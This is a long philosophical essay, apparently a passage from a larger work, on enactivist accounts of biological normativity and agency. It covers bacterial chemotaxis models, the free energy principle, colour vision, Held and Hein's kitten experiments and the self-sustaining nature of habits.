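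Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo deny that a lone organism has norms of any kind. They follow Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that getting something right requires a difference between being right and merely seeming right. On their view, that difference depends on a shared practice in which people can correct mistakes. A child who continues the series 2, 4, 6 with 9 has made a mistake, because there is an established way of counting in twos and somebody can correct the child. Salt, by contrast, is disposed to dissolve in water, but it doesn't dissolve correctly, and a grain that stayed solid would not be making a mistake. We can describe a bacterium's swimming the same way, as something it is disposed to do in certain conditions.

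Unlike the salt, the bacterium can die from what it does. In Barandiaran and Egbert's model, the difference between a wrong move and a right move that fails followed from the chemistry, without anyone correcting the cell. A Wittgensteinian can accept this and still object that the model shows which moves lead to death, and that it was the modellers who called some of them wrong.

The two sides seem to require different things of a norm. Following a rule as the child does requires the ability to treat one's own answer as open to correction, and there is no sign that a bacterium has it. A thing needs much less than this for some conditions to be worse for it than others. Drought is bad for a tree, although trees have no practice of correcting one another. Weber and Varela need to show both that starvation is bad for a bacterium and that the bacterium evaluates its surroundings. The objection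 is fairly weak against the first claim but stronger against the second.

Some critics argue that purpose depends on language. Hverven and Netland quote a 2015 article by Ekaterina Abramova and Villalobos that describes living beings as "essentially machines composed of chains of deterministic processes". On that account, real directedness at things begins only with human language. Hverven and Netland reply that this gives language too large a role, and they seem to be right. A baby reaches for a cup long before it can talk, and it is hard to believe that the reaching becomes purposeful only once the baby learns some words.

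### A failed kidney

One can also hold that norms are real and come from natural selection. Philosophers such as Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander say that an organ's function is whatever earlier organs of that kind did that caused selection to preserve them. On this view, kidneys are for filtering blood because ancestors whose kidneys filtered well left more descendants. On the organisational account, which Mossio and others have developed, an organ has a function if it now helps maintain an organism that in turn maintains the organ.

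The two accounts agree about a healthy kidney. They disagree when disease has left a woman's kidneys unable to filter anything and she lives on dialysis. On the selectionist account, filtering is still the kidneys' function because their evolutionary history is unchanged, and they are malfunctioning because they fail to perform it. On the organisational account in its simplest form, the kidneys no longer help keep her alive, so they have no function and therefore cannot malfunction. That is the wrong result, because they are malfunctioning. The dialysis machine does filter her blood, but her body neither builds nor repairs it, so it has no organisational function either.

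When a patient's kidneys stop filtering, a defender of the organisational account can look at what her body needs instead of what her kidneys do. Her body still produces urea and other waste that will kill her unless something removes it, and her kidneys used to remove it, so they are the organs that are failing. This gives the right answer for her, but it relies on history, even if only that of her own lifetime. It doesn't work for someone whose kidneys have never filtered anything. To say that these are malfunctioning, the defender has to compare them with other people's kidneys and explain what makes them all organs of one kind. The obvious explanation is common descent, which is much closer to the selectionist view.

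But selectionists have trouble explaining why kidney failure is bad for the woman. Selection preserves whatever helped ancestors reproduce, and a trait can spread by increasing the number of offspring even if it shortens its bearer's life. If an organ isn't doing what selection preserved it for, that doesn't by itself make anyone worse off.

The accounts also differ on a cell with no ancestors. If a chemist assembled an exact copy of *E. coli* from simple ingredients, none of its parts would have a function on the selectionist account. Yet it would swim and feed like any other *E. coli*, and it would die without food. If lack of sugar is bad for the original, it seems arbitrary to deny that it is bad for the copy. Selection seems to better explain what an organ is supposed to do, while present organisation seems to better explain what is good or bad for the organism. Weber and Varela mainly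 need the second claim, and they could accept the first without giving up much.

*On the naturalisation of teleology* (2021) raises the further difficulty that organisational accounts cannot identify the ultimate beneficiary of this activity. Each cell in a kidney tumour, for example, makes its own parts and membrane, so by the enactive standard it has a good of its own, which it may pursue until the patient dies. The patient also maintains herself, and what is good for the tumour is bad for her. Enactivists can accept two beneficiaries with opposed interests, since their argument never required there to be only one. They then have to explain why a person's purposes are those of the whole body rather than those of its trillions of cells.

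## What makes a living system an agent

An agent has to act, so it needs more than a norm by which things go well or badly for it. Enactivists usually rely on a definition that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde published in *Defining Agency* (2009).

Barandiaran and colleagues think earlier definitions of agency take too much for granted. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence defines an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on it through effectors. To apply this definition, you already have to know what perceiving and acting are. You can also view almost anything that way, including a thermostat. Barandiaran and colleagues instead start from a description they expect nobody to dispute, that an agent does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in a particular environment.

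Many philosophers of action require much more of an agent. Donald Davidson held that agents act for reasons, which takes beliefs, desires and a language. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, points out that the enactive definition requires none of these. Calling a bacterium an agent in the enactive sense therefore doesn't imply that it has intentions or deserves blame.

### Three conditions

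Barandiaran and colleagues call their conditions individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

Individuality means that a system distinguishes itself from its environment. A desk, a lamp and a pen make up a workplace only because somebody finds it useful to group them. A clock's parts are physically linked, but someone who wants to know the time still has to decide that the spring belongs to the clock and the dust on it doesn't. If every individual needed an observer to single it out, that observer, also an individual, would need another observer, and so on. Barandiaran and colleagues take this argument from Hans Jonas and conclude that agents must single themselves out, which a living thing does by producing itself.

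Interactional asymmetry means the system changes how it and its surroundings affect each other, in a way the surroundings typically do not. Mutual influence alone doesn't identify an agent, because a swimmer and the water move each other, though only the swimmer is an agent.

Normativity means that the system makes these changes according to a norm of its own, by which it can succeed or fail. A planet's motion has no such norm, because a planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity. A Parkinson's tremor has none either. It comes from the person's own body, but it isn't something the person does, and nothing would count as the tremor going wrong.

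Barandiaran and colleagues hold that each condition is necessary and that together they are sufficient. Their only argument for sufficiency is that they find it hard to conceive of a system that meets all three and is not an agent.

### The diver at the edge of the cliff

Asymmetry is the hardest of the three to define. Energy is an obvious test, since an agent seems to power its own actions, but it fails in some cases. A cell that pumps ions out through its membrane passes the test, and a cell that bursts because water floods in does not. A gliding bird also fails because it gets most of its energy from the wind, even though it steers with slight movements of its wings and gliding is something it does.

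Another test is statistical. If changes in the system reliably precede and help predict changes in its surroundings, the system may be the source of the activity. Barandiaran and colleagues reply with the example of two people going over a cliff, one diving into the sea and the other falling. Only the diver is acting, but gravity and air resistance dominate both descents after the first split second, so statistics could hardly separate them without a large sample of almost identical jumps.

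The diver also shows what is wrong with the energy test. When a 60 kg person dives from 10 metres, gravity supplies about 5,900 joules, and the diver supplies well under a tenth of that by pushing off the rock.

Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look for a change in the conditions of the interaction. If *S* is the state of the system and *E* the state of its environment, their equations amount to:

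d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*) during an interval *T*, where *p* is part of *Q*

The first two equations are symmetrical. Changes in the system and in the environment each depend on the states of both. *Q* stands for all the conditions that determine how the two affect each other. The third equation breaks the symmetry because changes in some of those conditions, *p*, depend only on the system's state, *S*.

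For the diver, *S* includes posture and muscle tension, and *E* includes the rock, the air and the sea. *Q* includes gravity, the height of the cliff and the contact between feet and rock. While the diver stands still, the rock pushes up as hard as gravity pulls down. During a short interval *T*, a series of muscle movements ends the contact, and this change is Δ*p*. The upper two equations still hold, but with the new value of *p* they describe free fall. If a gust of wind blows someone off the same cliff, *p* changes in the same way, but the environment causes the change.

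The same muscle movements on a pavement would result in a hop, so which action they produce depends on the rest of *Q*. The diver also does not have to keep changing *p*. The fall is part of the dive, even though the diver can do little about it in mid-air.

The other two conditions apply to the diver too. The diver's body keeps rebuilding itself, so it is an individual. A dive can also go wrong, unlike a fall caused by a gust. But diving off a cliff does nothing to keep the diver alive, so its norm would have to come from a self-sustaining habit rather than from metabolism. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for both kinds of norm.

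Asymmetry alone does not exclude a thermostat. When its metal strip bends, it closes a switch and so changes how the room and the boiler affect each other. A modeller can also often choose what to treat as a parameter. If the angle of a bird's wing counts as part of *S*, nothing in *Q* has changed and the asymmetry is gone. Barandiaran and colleagues admit this problem and call their account of asymmetry incomplete, but they argue that not every constraint can be rewritten as a variable. Their example is the diver's relation to the cliff edge. They may be right about the diver, but it is less clear that their argument also applies to the bird's wing.

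### Five cases and a definition

Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases:

| Case | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Follows its own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
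| Bacterium whose metabolism affects its swimming | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A gas isn't an agent, because it has no limits of its own, only those of its container. A system also isn't an agent just because an interaction is good for it. In passive osmosis, water crosses a cell's membrane because of a difference in concentration. The result may be just what the cell needs, but the cell has not brought it about. Similarly, when a mother cat moves her kitten closer to keep it warm, the mother is the one meeting the kitten's need.

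They credit the tremor and the bacterium with asymmetry because in each case the system is the "energetic and dynamic source of the movements", which is odd, since this sounds like the two tests they have just rejected. The tremor also counts as asymmetric under the third equation, because a shaking hand changes its grip on a cup. But they also say that an isolated mechanism inside an agent must not be what drives it to act, and by that standard the tremor fails on asymmetry before norms are considered. The tremor is not an action either way, but the standard causes trouble for the bacterium.

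Their full definition says that a system *S* is an agent for a particular coupling with its environment if and only if:

1. *S* is an open autonomous system, a precarious network whose processes depend on and enable one another. It also depends on conditions that its environment affects.
2. *S* changes the constraints on the coupling adaptively, which here means that the change helps to maintain some of the processes that make up *S*.

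Agency is therefore relative to a coupling. A woman can be an agent when she lifts a cup and not when her hand shakes.

Taken literally, the second clause implies that every action succeeds. If a bacterium swims toward food but starves before reaching it, the swimming has not helped maintain the bacterium, so it would not count as an action. Yet Barandiaran and colleagues want agents to be capable of failure. The clause works better if it requires only that changes of this kind usually help the agent maintain itself.

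They add in a footnote that the system as a whole must do the regulating, because a controller with a fixed norm would constrain the rest of the system from outside. A year earlier, Barandiaran and Moreno had argued that a regulator must be partly separate from the metabolism it serves. The two demands are compatible only if the separate part keeps responding to the state of the whole. Experiments are needed to determine whether a bacterium's steering does this.

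### What *E. coli* swims towards

In 1969 the biologist Julius Adler studied which chemicals attract bacteria. Lecuit's Collège de France lecture *Cellular Motility* reproduces his article. Adler filled a fine glass tube with a chemical solution and pushed it into a suspension of *E. coli*. After an hour he took the tube out, washed the outside, spread the contents on a plate and counted the colonies that grew by the next day. If many more bacteria had entered than would enter a tube without the chemical, it was an attractant. Glucose attracted them at about 0.07 milligrams per litre.

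Adler concluded that *E. coli* detects the chemicals that attract it directly, through what he called chemoreceptors, rather than responding to the energy or products it gets from them. The bacteria grow well on glycerol but were not attracted to it. They swam strongly towards the amino acid serine but not towards pyruvate, which they make from serine and readily use. Two mutant strains that lacked all three enzymes needed to metabolise the sugar galactose still swam strongly towards it.

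A mutant bacterium that cannot use galactose gains nothing by swimming towards it. The mutant could still be an agent, since people are agents even when they eat sweeteners that don't nourish them. But people can learn that a sweetener leaves them hungry and eat something else. On Adler's account, the mutant's metabolism doesn't affect its steering in the short run, so the steering looks like the controller with a fixed norm that is excluded in the footnote. Barandiaran and colleagues ask what to say about a reflex that works independently of the rest of the organism and still does it good, but they leave the question open. They avoid it in their table by choosing a bacterium whose metabolism does affect its swimming.

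In some bacteria, chemotaxis (movement guided by chemicals) depends on metabolism. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) reviews the evidence. The soil bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense* ignores chemicals that resemble its attractants but that it cannot metabolise. If you block its metabolism of one attractant, it stops approaching that one but still approaches the others.

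Even *E. coli* is more complex than Adler thought, since it seems to steer partly by receptors that work independently of its metabolism and partly by its metabolic state. Igor Zhulin and colleagues saw it swim towards glycerol at concentrations like those Adler had used, and its attraction to oxygen depends on its using the oxygen. It fits the definition much better when it steers by its metabolic state.

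### A model in which metabolism does the steering

Egbert and colleagues wanted to know how much a bacterium could do without receptors. They simulated 100 bacteria, spaced evenly on a square 200 units wide. Inside each bacterium, a catalyst turns an energy source and a raw material into more catalyst and some waste. The catalyst also decays, so its level falls when supplies are short.

A simulated bacterium either runs in a straight line or tumbles on the spot and faces a random new direction. At every step, its chance of tumbling is proportional to the amount of catalyst it contains. A well-fed bacterium therefore tumbles so often that it stays where it is, and a hungry one wanders until it finds somewhere better. Unlike *E. coli* in the standard account, the simulated bacterium doesn't compare the present concentration with an earlier one.

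They ran six experiments:

- With a single patch of food, the bacteria gathered there.
- When a second food was available everywhere at half the first food's peak concentration, they mostly stayed put and did not gather at the patch.
- With two foods in different corners, they gathered at both. After the program added a chemical that blocked the use of one food, they drifted away from that corner only.
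- With food everywhere and a metabolic poison in one area, they moved away from the poison.
- One food was useless without an ingredient found only along the opposite edge. It attracted bacteria that had already picked up the ingredient, and no others.
- Two resources increased in perpendicular directions and a poison covered part of the square. The bacteria gathered where the combination let their metabolism run well, which was not where either resource was most plentiful.

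The first four results match behaviour that biologists have seen in real bacteria. The poison experiments are the most interesting for the definition. No receptor detects the poison, and nothing in the program labels it as bad. The bacterium leaves because the poison slows its metabolism, so it can respond suitably to a substance that neither it nor any ancestor has met. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo argue in a follow-up, *Behavioral metabolution*, that this amounts to evaluating new chemicals on the spot and can affect how a population evolves.

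This partly answers the worry that only natural selection could make a regulator suit a cell's needs. But more catalyst has to make tumbling more frequent. If it made tumbling rarer, the same bacterium would settle where it starved. So selection or luck has to produce that one connection, though not a separate response to every chemical.

Egbert and colleagues present the model as a proof of concept. In it, swimming uses none of the bacteria's energy, the food never runs out, and the program supplies the membrane and the means of swimming ready-made. They measured where the bacteria ended up, but not whether steering helped them live longer. The model is good evidence that metabolism could steer a cell, but only weak evidence about a system that meets all three conditions at once.

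Real cells may have a mechanism of this kind. Fumarate, a product of ordinary metabolism, acts directly on the motor that turns the flagella, making tumbling more likely. *E. coli* can still move towards chemicals after losing most of its usual signalling proteins. When Egbert and colleagues wrote, nobody had tested whether fumarate guides this movement.

A cell that steers by metabolism alone can respond to a place only after the place has begun to affect it. In *Bacterial chemotaxis*, Egbert (2013) used a similar model and found situations in which simple versions of either strategy fail to prolong survival. Egbert also showed that a simple switch between the two is enough to combine them. An agent may do best with some receptors that work independently of its metabolism, provided its metabolism can override them.

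### Whether agents add a new kind of cause

Barandiaran (2025) goes further in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, where he argues that agents bring a distinct kind of causation, in which actions replace events, norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria. He starts with the example of a whispered word, which carries about a billionth of a joule of sound but can set millions of people travelling to another country. Pushing them there would take at least a billion joules.

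The comparison shows that the travellers supply the energy and the whisper only triggers its release. But a spark also triggers the release of energy in a barrel of gunpowder, which is not an agent. Agency depends on how the travellers are organised, which is the subject of the three conditions.

Barandiaran says that agency emerges from physical processes, and recommends the philosopher C. D. Broad's 1925 definition of emergence. By this definition, a property of a whole is emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of how the parts behave alone or in other wholes. The simulated bacteria don't seem to have any such property. Everything they do follows from reaction rates and a rule about tumbling, which is why a computer can calculate it. Saying that a bacterium stopped because it had enough food is still informative, since this covers many different mixtures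 of chemicals. So an explanation by norms can be useful even if norms are not an extra kind of cause. To show that norms are an extra kind of cause, Barandiaran would need a weaker definition of emergence or a relevant difference between real cells and the model.

### Why having a goal is not enough

Under the 2009 definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because its processes don't produce or sustain one another and someone else chooses the temperature it keeps. It would count as an agent under a simpler definition that required only reliably reaching a goal.

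López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, nevertheless group the 2009 definition with accounts that equate agency with goal-directedness, and object that flames, hurricanes and thermostats also show stable behaviour. The objection is sound against those accounts, but the 2009 definition excludes thermostats because they do not meet its individuality condition, and flames because they do not regulate their interactions with their surroundings.

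López-Díaz and Gershenson's own proposal is stricter. They separate autonomy, in which a system regenerates the constraints that keep it going, from goal-directedness, in which its activity favours its survival. They place the start of agency at the point where such a system also changes its coupling with its surroundings in anticipation of possible futures. The gradient-climbing *E. coli* might qualify, since a rise in concentration over the last few seconds is a sign of more food ahead. The simulated bacteria probably would not, because they respond only to the amount of catalyst they have now. The proposal seems too strict if it means that a cell escaping from a poison is not acting, but it does capture a real difference between responding to harm and avoiding it in advance.

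### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has offered a much more general account. His free energy principle began as a theory of the brain, and he later extended it to all living things. The extended version relies on two assumptions.

One of Friston's assumptions is that a boundary, which he calls a Markov blanket, separates the system's internal states from external ones. Inside and outside affect each other only through the blanket's sensory and active states. Once you know the state of the blanket, learning about the outside tells you nothing more about the inside.

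The other assumption is that the system settles into a steady state. It may keep moving, but the share of time it spends in each condition stays the same. You can then say how surprising a condition is, by taking the negative logarithm of its probability. A condition that the system is in half the time has a surprise of about 0.7, and one that it is in 1% of the time has a surprise of about 4.6. Free energy is a quantity that can never be lower than surprise:

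free energy = −ln *p*(*s*) + *D*

Here *s* is the system's sensory state. A theorist can interpret the system's internal states as beliefs about what caused *s*, and *D*, which is never negative, measures how far those beliefs are from the best possible inference. Friston argued in 2013 that any system meeting his assumptions will appear to actively keep itself intact. A fish that stays in water, for example, avoids a condition that would be very surprising for a fish. Some of his followers say the principle absorbs the theory of autopoiesis.

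Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022) reject this in *Laying down a forking path*. Their simplest objection is that a system can stay intact without producing itself, as a crystal does. They also object that Friston assumes his systems have a blanket, whereas a cell has to make its membrane. Finally, a membrane does not mediate everything that gets in, since heat and ionising radiation affect a cell's interior directly. Di Paolo and colleagues think better definitions might resolve this last problem.

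Their main objection concerns history, and they regard it as an actual incompatibility. When an agent changes the conditions of its coupling, it changes the rules by which it and its surroundings develop. A steady state requires a fixed pattern of probabilities, so they argue that it cannot accommodate what the third equation describes. A person who learns to drive, for example, develops a new pattern rather than returning to an existing one.

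This seems right about learning to drive but too strong about agency in general. Suppose a bacterium runs nine-tenths of the time and tumbles the rest, day after day. Its coupling keeps changing, but the pattern of changes is steady. If you treat the mode of swimming as one more variable, Friston's assumption can hold. Di Paolo and colleagues foresee this reply and answer that it would make all of an agent's activities routine. A simple bacterium's activities may well be routine, so the objection is strongest against the principle as a theory of animals that learn and develop.

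Friston's side has two answers. Wanja Wiese and Friston had already described the steady state as an idealisation that need hold only for the period under study. Di Paolo and colleagues reply that the principle is then no longer universal, and that something else must determine when it applies. In 2023 Friston and others published a version that describes the paths a system takes through time and does not require a steady state. This meets much of the objection about history, but the new version still starts by dividing the world into internal, external and blanket states, so it does not explain how a system comes to produce that division.

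The principle also does little to distinguish agents from other systems. Two pendulum clocks that fall into step can fit its mathematics, but nobody thinks they are acting. Michael Kirchhoff, who has defended the principle, and Tom Froese proposed in 2017 adding the enactive conditions to exclude such cases. Their proposal is sensible because the mathematics can describe how an agent behaves, but the three conditions would still be needed to identify the agent.

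### Phones, kittens and queues

The 2009 definition does not mention chemistry, and Barandiaran and colleagues say that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. Tomczyk applies the definition's three conditions to systems that are not alive as wholes, beginning with a person who solves a problem with a smartphone. The person and the phone each affect what the other does next. Tomczyk argues that together they form a system that sets its own boundary, starts its own activity and pursues its own goal. She grants that the human is responsible for meeting all three conditions, but thinks it doesn't matter where in the system they are met.

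It does seem to matter for individuality. The phone would stay intact in a drawer, and its owner would survive without it, so they don't sustain each other as the parts of a cell do. If the agency comes entirely from the living part, the example shows that an agent can use or even include something lifeless, but not that an agent can do without life.

Fred Cummins, whom Tomczyk follows here, uses the kitten to argue that an agent's boundaries depend on the observer. If you count mother and kitten as one system, the movement that warms the kitten comes from inside it, and all three conditions appear to hold. This is hard to reject under the 2009 definition as worded, because it requires only that each process depend on some other process in the network and enable some other. Any two cats taken together meet that requirement, since every process in each cat already does. The definition also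 needs to require that each part of the network depend on the rest, if only indirectly. The pair would then fail, because the mother can live without the kitten.

It is difficult to say what the parts of a group are. The systems theorist John Mingers objects that a group doesn't produce its members, who can leave it and can belong to several groups at once. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann had avoided this problem by treating communications as the parts, each of which leads to further communications. Mingers replies that people produce communications, and that Luhmann never explains how.

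Tomczyk also borrows the example of a queue from the philosopher Dave Elder-Vass. A queue makes people behave in a way that no single member could enforce. Each person keeps to the order because the others do, and if somebody pushes in, the rest object. So a queue has processes that sustain one another, and it corrects departures from a norm. But this correction happens inside the queue and does little to change how the queue deals with its surroundings. A firm that cuts its prices when its reserves run low comes closer to being an agent, because it changes its dealings with customers in order to survive. Whether the firm is also an individual is as contentious as Stafford Beer's view that firms produce themselves.

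## From single cells to animals and people

A bacterium that steers by its metabolism meets the enactive conditions for agency, and its norms concern staying alive. A cellist practising a difficult passage also follows norms, but her survival doesn't depend on playing it well. Unlike a bacterium, she also has a nervous system. Varela thought that a nervous system has the same general kind of organisation as a cell and gives an animal a second way of being an individual.

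### The loop through the brain

Varela observed that many-celled organisms have nervous systems when moving about is part of how they live. One exception is *Trichoplax*, a flat sea animal a few millimetres across that glides on tiny beating hairs and has no neurons. But a large or fast animal has to coordinate distant parts of its body, and neurons can do this because their long branches reach many other cells.

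Neurons connect the sense organs to the muscles, and the muscles change what the sense organs pick up. If you turn your head to the left, the room moves to the right across your view, and what you see guides your next movement. Experimenters usually present a stimulus that doesn't depend on what the animal is doing. Varela thought such experiments were a poor guide to ordinary life, in which an animal's own movements bring about most of what it senses.

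He modelled his definition of neural closure on the definition of autopoiesis. The nervous system is a network of smaller networks that act on one another, and their joint activity does two things:

1. It continuously maintains stable relations between sensing and moving.
2. It gives rise to the behaviour of the whole organism as a unit that moves through space.

An eye reflex illustrates the first clause. If you shake your head while reading, your eyes turn the other way by about the same amount, and the words stay sharp. If you shake the page instead, they blur. People who put on magnifying spectacles find that the scene slips whenever they move their heads, but within days the network restores the relation between head movement and sight by strengthening the reflex, and the slipping mostly stops.

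Varela called the result of this activity a cognitive identity. A cell is a unit because it has a boundary in space, whereas at this level an animal is a unit because of how it perceives and moves. The animal also has a world in Varela's sense, because it has to like, dislike or ignore whatever it meets.

The parallel with the cell is looser than the matching clauses suggest. Bich and Arnellos pointed out that neurons don't produce one another by firing. The second clause also assumes that the animal is already a single body, whereas a cell has to make itself one through a network that produces its own membrane. A cat's nervous system doesn't make the cat a single body, since an anaesthetised cat is still one cat even though it isn't behaving. Varela expressly took the unity of the many-celled body for granted, so his second identity depends on a first one that he did not explain.

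He also cited virtual reality. After about fifteen minutes with the crude headsets of the early 1990s, people felt that they had a body in the simulated space and could fly through its walls. Varela concluded that a brain can make a convincing world out of almost any material. But the illusion depends on the picture changing correctly as the head turns, and when the picture lags, people often feel sick. Virtual reality is therefore good evidence that the loop between moving and seeing matters, but weaker evidence that outside input hardly matters.

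### What colour depends on

Colour vision shows how much an animal's world can depend on its nervous system. An eye has one or more types of light receptor, and the response of type *i* is roughly

*r*ᵢ = Σ *E*(λ) *S*ᵢ(λ),

where *E*(λ) is the energy of the light at wavelength λ, *S*ᵢ(λ) is the receptor's sensitivity at that wavelength, and the sum runs over all wavelengths. Under the same viewing conditions, two lights look identical if they produce the same response in every type of receptor.

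Suppose an animal has two receptors, P and Q. P gives a response of 1 to yellow or red light, and Q gives a response of 1 to yellow or green. The animal cannot tell pure yellow from a mixture of red and green, because both lights produce a response of 1 in each receptor. A related animal with a third receptor, R, that responds only to yellow could tell them apart, because R gives 1 for pure yellow and 0 for the mixture.

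An animal's colour space has one dimension for each independent comparison the animal can make. Most people have three dimensions, most other mammals have two, goldfish and many birds have four, and pigeons may have five. Honeybees also have three, but they see from about 300 to 650 nanometres, which includes ultraviolet, whereas we see from about 400 to 700. The number of receptor types sets only an upper limit on the number of dimensions, since some mantis shrimps have about twelve types and are rather bad at telling colours apart. An extra dimension adds differences that don't correspond to any between our colours, as well as finer shades of the colours we know.

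*Ways of coloring* (Thompson, Palacios and Varela, 1992) uses such comparisons to argue against two common views of colour. Researchers who build computer models of vision tend to hold that colour is in the object. They identify it with surface reflectance, the proportion of light that a surface reflects at each wavelength, and say that colour vision exists to detect it. Physiologists tend to hold that colour is in the head. The paper argues that an explanation must include both the animal's experience and its surroundings, and that vision guides the animal's activity in an environment that this activity has largely determined.

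The philosopher David Hilbert defended the view that colour is reflectance. Thompson (1995), in *Colour vision, evolution, and perceptual content*, argued that the colour vision of different animals doesn't converge on any single type of property in the environment. Someone on Hilbert's side can answer that bees and people both detect reflectance but group surfaces differently, much as one librarian might sort books by height and another by weight, both of which are real properties. This answer works well for petals and fruit, but bees also find their direction using the colour of the sky, which has no surface.

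The comparisons therefore show that an animal's body determines which differences in light it can detect, but not that the differences themselves depend on the animal. Flowers provide some evidence that animals' activity also shapes their environment. Lars Chittka's comparisons of insects with their relatives suggest that bees' three receptor types are older than flowering plants. If so, flowers evolved to suit the eyes of their visitors, and part of what a bee sees today exists because of how earlier insects saw and behaved.

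### Held and Hein's kittens

*The Embodied Mind* also relies on an experiment that the American psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. They wanted to know whether an animal can learn to guide itself by sight if it sees the right things but its own walking doesn't cause the changes in its view.

They used ten pairs of kittens. Each pair spent three hours a day inside a striped cylinder, at opposite ends of a beam that turned around a central post. The active kitten walked in a harness, while the passive kitten rode in a basket. A linkage moved the basket whenever the active kitten moved, so that both had much the same view. Before this, eight pairs had lived in darkness until one kitten was strong enough to pull the apparatus, at about eight to twelve weeks old. The other two pairs had spent time in the light while held still.

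Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a patterned surface just below it on one side and far below it on the other. A kitten stood on a bridge across the middle and could step down on either side. Every active kitten chose the shallow side in all twelve of its trials. The passive kittens chose the two sides about equally often. They also did not stretch out their paws when an experimenter lowered them towards a table, or blink at an approaching object.

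*Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) gives the exposure as three hours a day for eight weeks. That seems to be a slip, since Held wrote in 1965 that the active kittens behaved normally after an average of about 30 hours in the apparatus, or about ten days at that rate.

*The Embodied Mind* takes the study as support for the view that we see objects through "the visual guidance of action" and not by extracting their features. It overstates the result when it says the passive kittens behaved as if they were blind. Their eyes followed moving objects, and after two days of running about in a lighted room, the passive kittens from the eight dark-reared pairs passed the tests they had failed. They had lacked a particular skill, which they acquired quickly once they could walk around and look.

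A follow-up by the same group makes it less likely that being carried had simply made the kittens timid or sleepy. Each kitten saw with one eye while it walked and with the other while it was passively moved. Later it avoided the drop when it used the first eye but not when it used the second. Timidity or sleepiness should have affected its behavior with both eyes.

Other researchers had trouble replicating the original result. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues had some kittens watch toy cars race around a track and let others drive their own cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. Neither group walked, but both later distinguished the deep side from the shallow one. Kittens that had similar exposure to light but nothing to hold their attention did not. Walk's group concluded that attention is what matters. Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020), in *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, reply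 that all these kittens could still move their heads and eyes, so they may have learned from those movements. This is a fair point, but it also weakens the 1963 experiment, because its passive kittens could move their heads too.

Held's studies of adults raise a similar difficulty. People who wore prisms that shifted everything sideways learned to correct for the shift if they walked around, but not if they moved in a wheelchair, whether an experimenter pushed it or they propelled it themselves. Bermejo and his co-authors suggest that driving a wheelchair is a new activity with its own standards of success, and takes longer to learn. They predict that the drivers would eventually adapt, and that experienced wheelchair users would do so sooner. But other experimenters found that people could adapt without moving at all.

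The kittens' behaviour also may not reflect what they saw, since a passive kitten might have seen the drop perfectly well without yet knowing what to do with its legs. A later study put pairs of mice on trackballs in front of screens, with one mouse's walking controlling both displays. The visual cortex developed poorly in the mice that had no control. But those mice could try to move in one direction while the picture moved in another, so they lost the regular connection between movement and sight as well as control of the display.

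Froese and Ortiz-Garin tried to remove only control over the movement, using people, who can report what they perceive. They seated 35 pairs of blindfolded volunteers, with partners on opposite sides of a box. Each person held a device that turns distance into vibration, and a bar joined the two devices so that they always moved together. One partner moved the bar and the other let it carry their hand. Over 60 trials, they judged which of two objects, 5 and 8 centimetres wide, was the wider. The experiment produced no evidence that the active person perceived better. But it was a pilot, and several people said they had solved the task without perceiving anything in space, so the question remains largely open.

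Together, these studies support the claim that moving around is an effective way for an animal to learn how its movements will change its view, and that under some conditions it may be the only way. They don't establish that seeing consists in guiding action, which is the conclusion *The Embodied Mind* drew from them.

### Habits that keep themselves going

Neural closure gives an animal a way of acting, but it doesn't explain why a cellist minds playing out of tune. Di Paolo, Barandiaran and others have tried to explain this with sensorimotor autonomy, the idea that habits can sustain themselves somewhat as metabolism does, and can therefore have norms of their own.

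In *The Enactive Approach to Habits*, Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese (2019) describe a habit as including processes in the brain, the rest of the body and the surroundings. Nail-biting, for example, needs the right neural connections, a hand that strays to the mouth and nails long enough to bite. Each repetition strengthens the connections and makes the next more likely, so the habit produces the conditions for its own repetition. If the person stops for long enough, the connections weaken and the habit tends to fade.

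Matthew Egbert and Barandiaran built a simulated robot on this principle in 2014. The robot records each combination of sensing and moving it has been in and how that combination was changing. When the robot comes near a recorded combination again, the record pushes it to change in the same way. Each visit strengthens the record, which otherwise fades. The robot developed stable patterns of movement around a light without any reward. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese say the robot has no internal representation of its surroundings. But it stores traces of past encounters and uses them to guide its behaviour, which comes fairly close to what Piccinini means by a representation.

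If a habit sustains itself, a movement can go well or badly by that habit's standard. A fast typist who sits down at a foreign keyboard keeps hitting the wrong letters, although nothing threatens her life. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese cite Ivo Kohler's experiments, in which people wore goggles that distorted their vision. The wearers blundered about at first, then slowly regained their skill. Metabolism can't easily explain what they were correcting, since they were in no direct danger.

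However, self-reinforcement alone is not enough to produce norms. People crossing a lawn tend to walk where others have worn the grass away, and their walking keeps it worn. The path would grow over if they stopped. It sustains itself in much the same way as nail-biting, yet nothing is good or bad for a path. Barandiaran's position offers an answer. He thinks that an isolated habit is rigid, and that autonomy belongs to a whole web of habits, which, unlike a path, can drop or adjust some of its members to keep the rest going. But then the norms belong to the web, and it is misleading to say that each habit has its own.

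### When a habit works against survival

A person's network of habits can work against their body. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese mention a man who died of exhaustion after playing an online game for two days. They define a bad habit as one that sustains itself but harms the person's well-being, because it consistently overrides other habits that the situation calls for. Their example of a harmless conflict is a cellist who climbs mountains. Climbing may strain her hands, but it becomes a bad habit only if it keeps displacing the other activities in her life.

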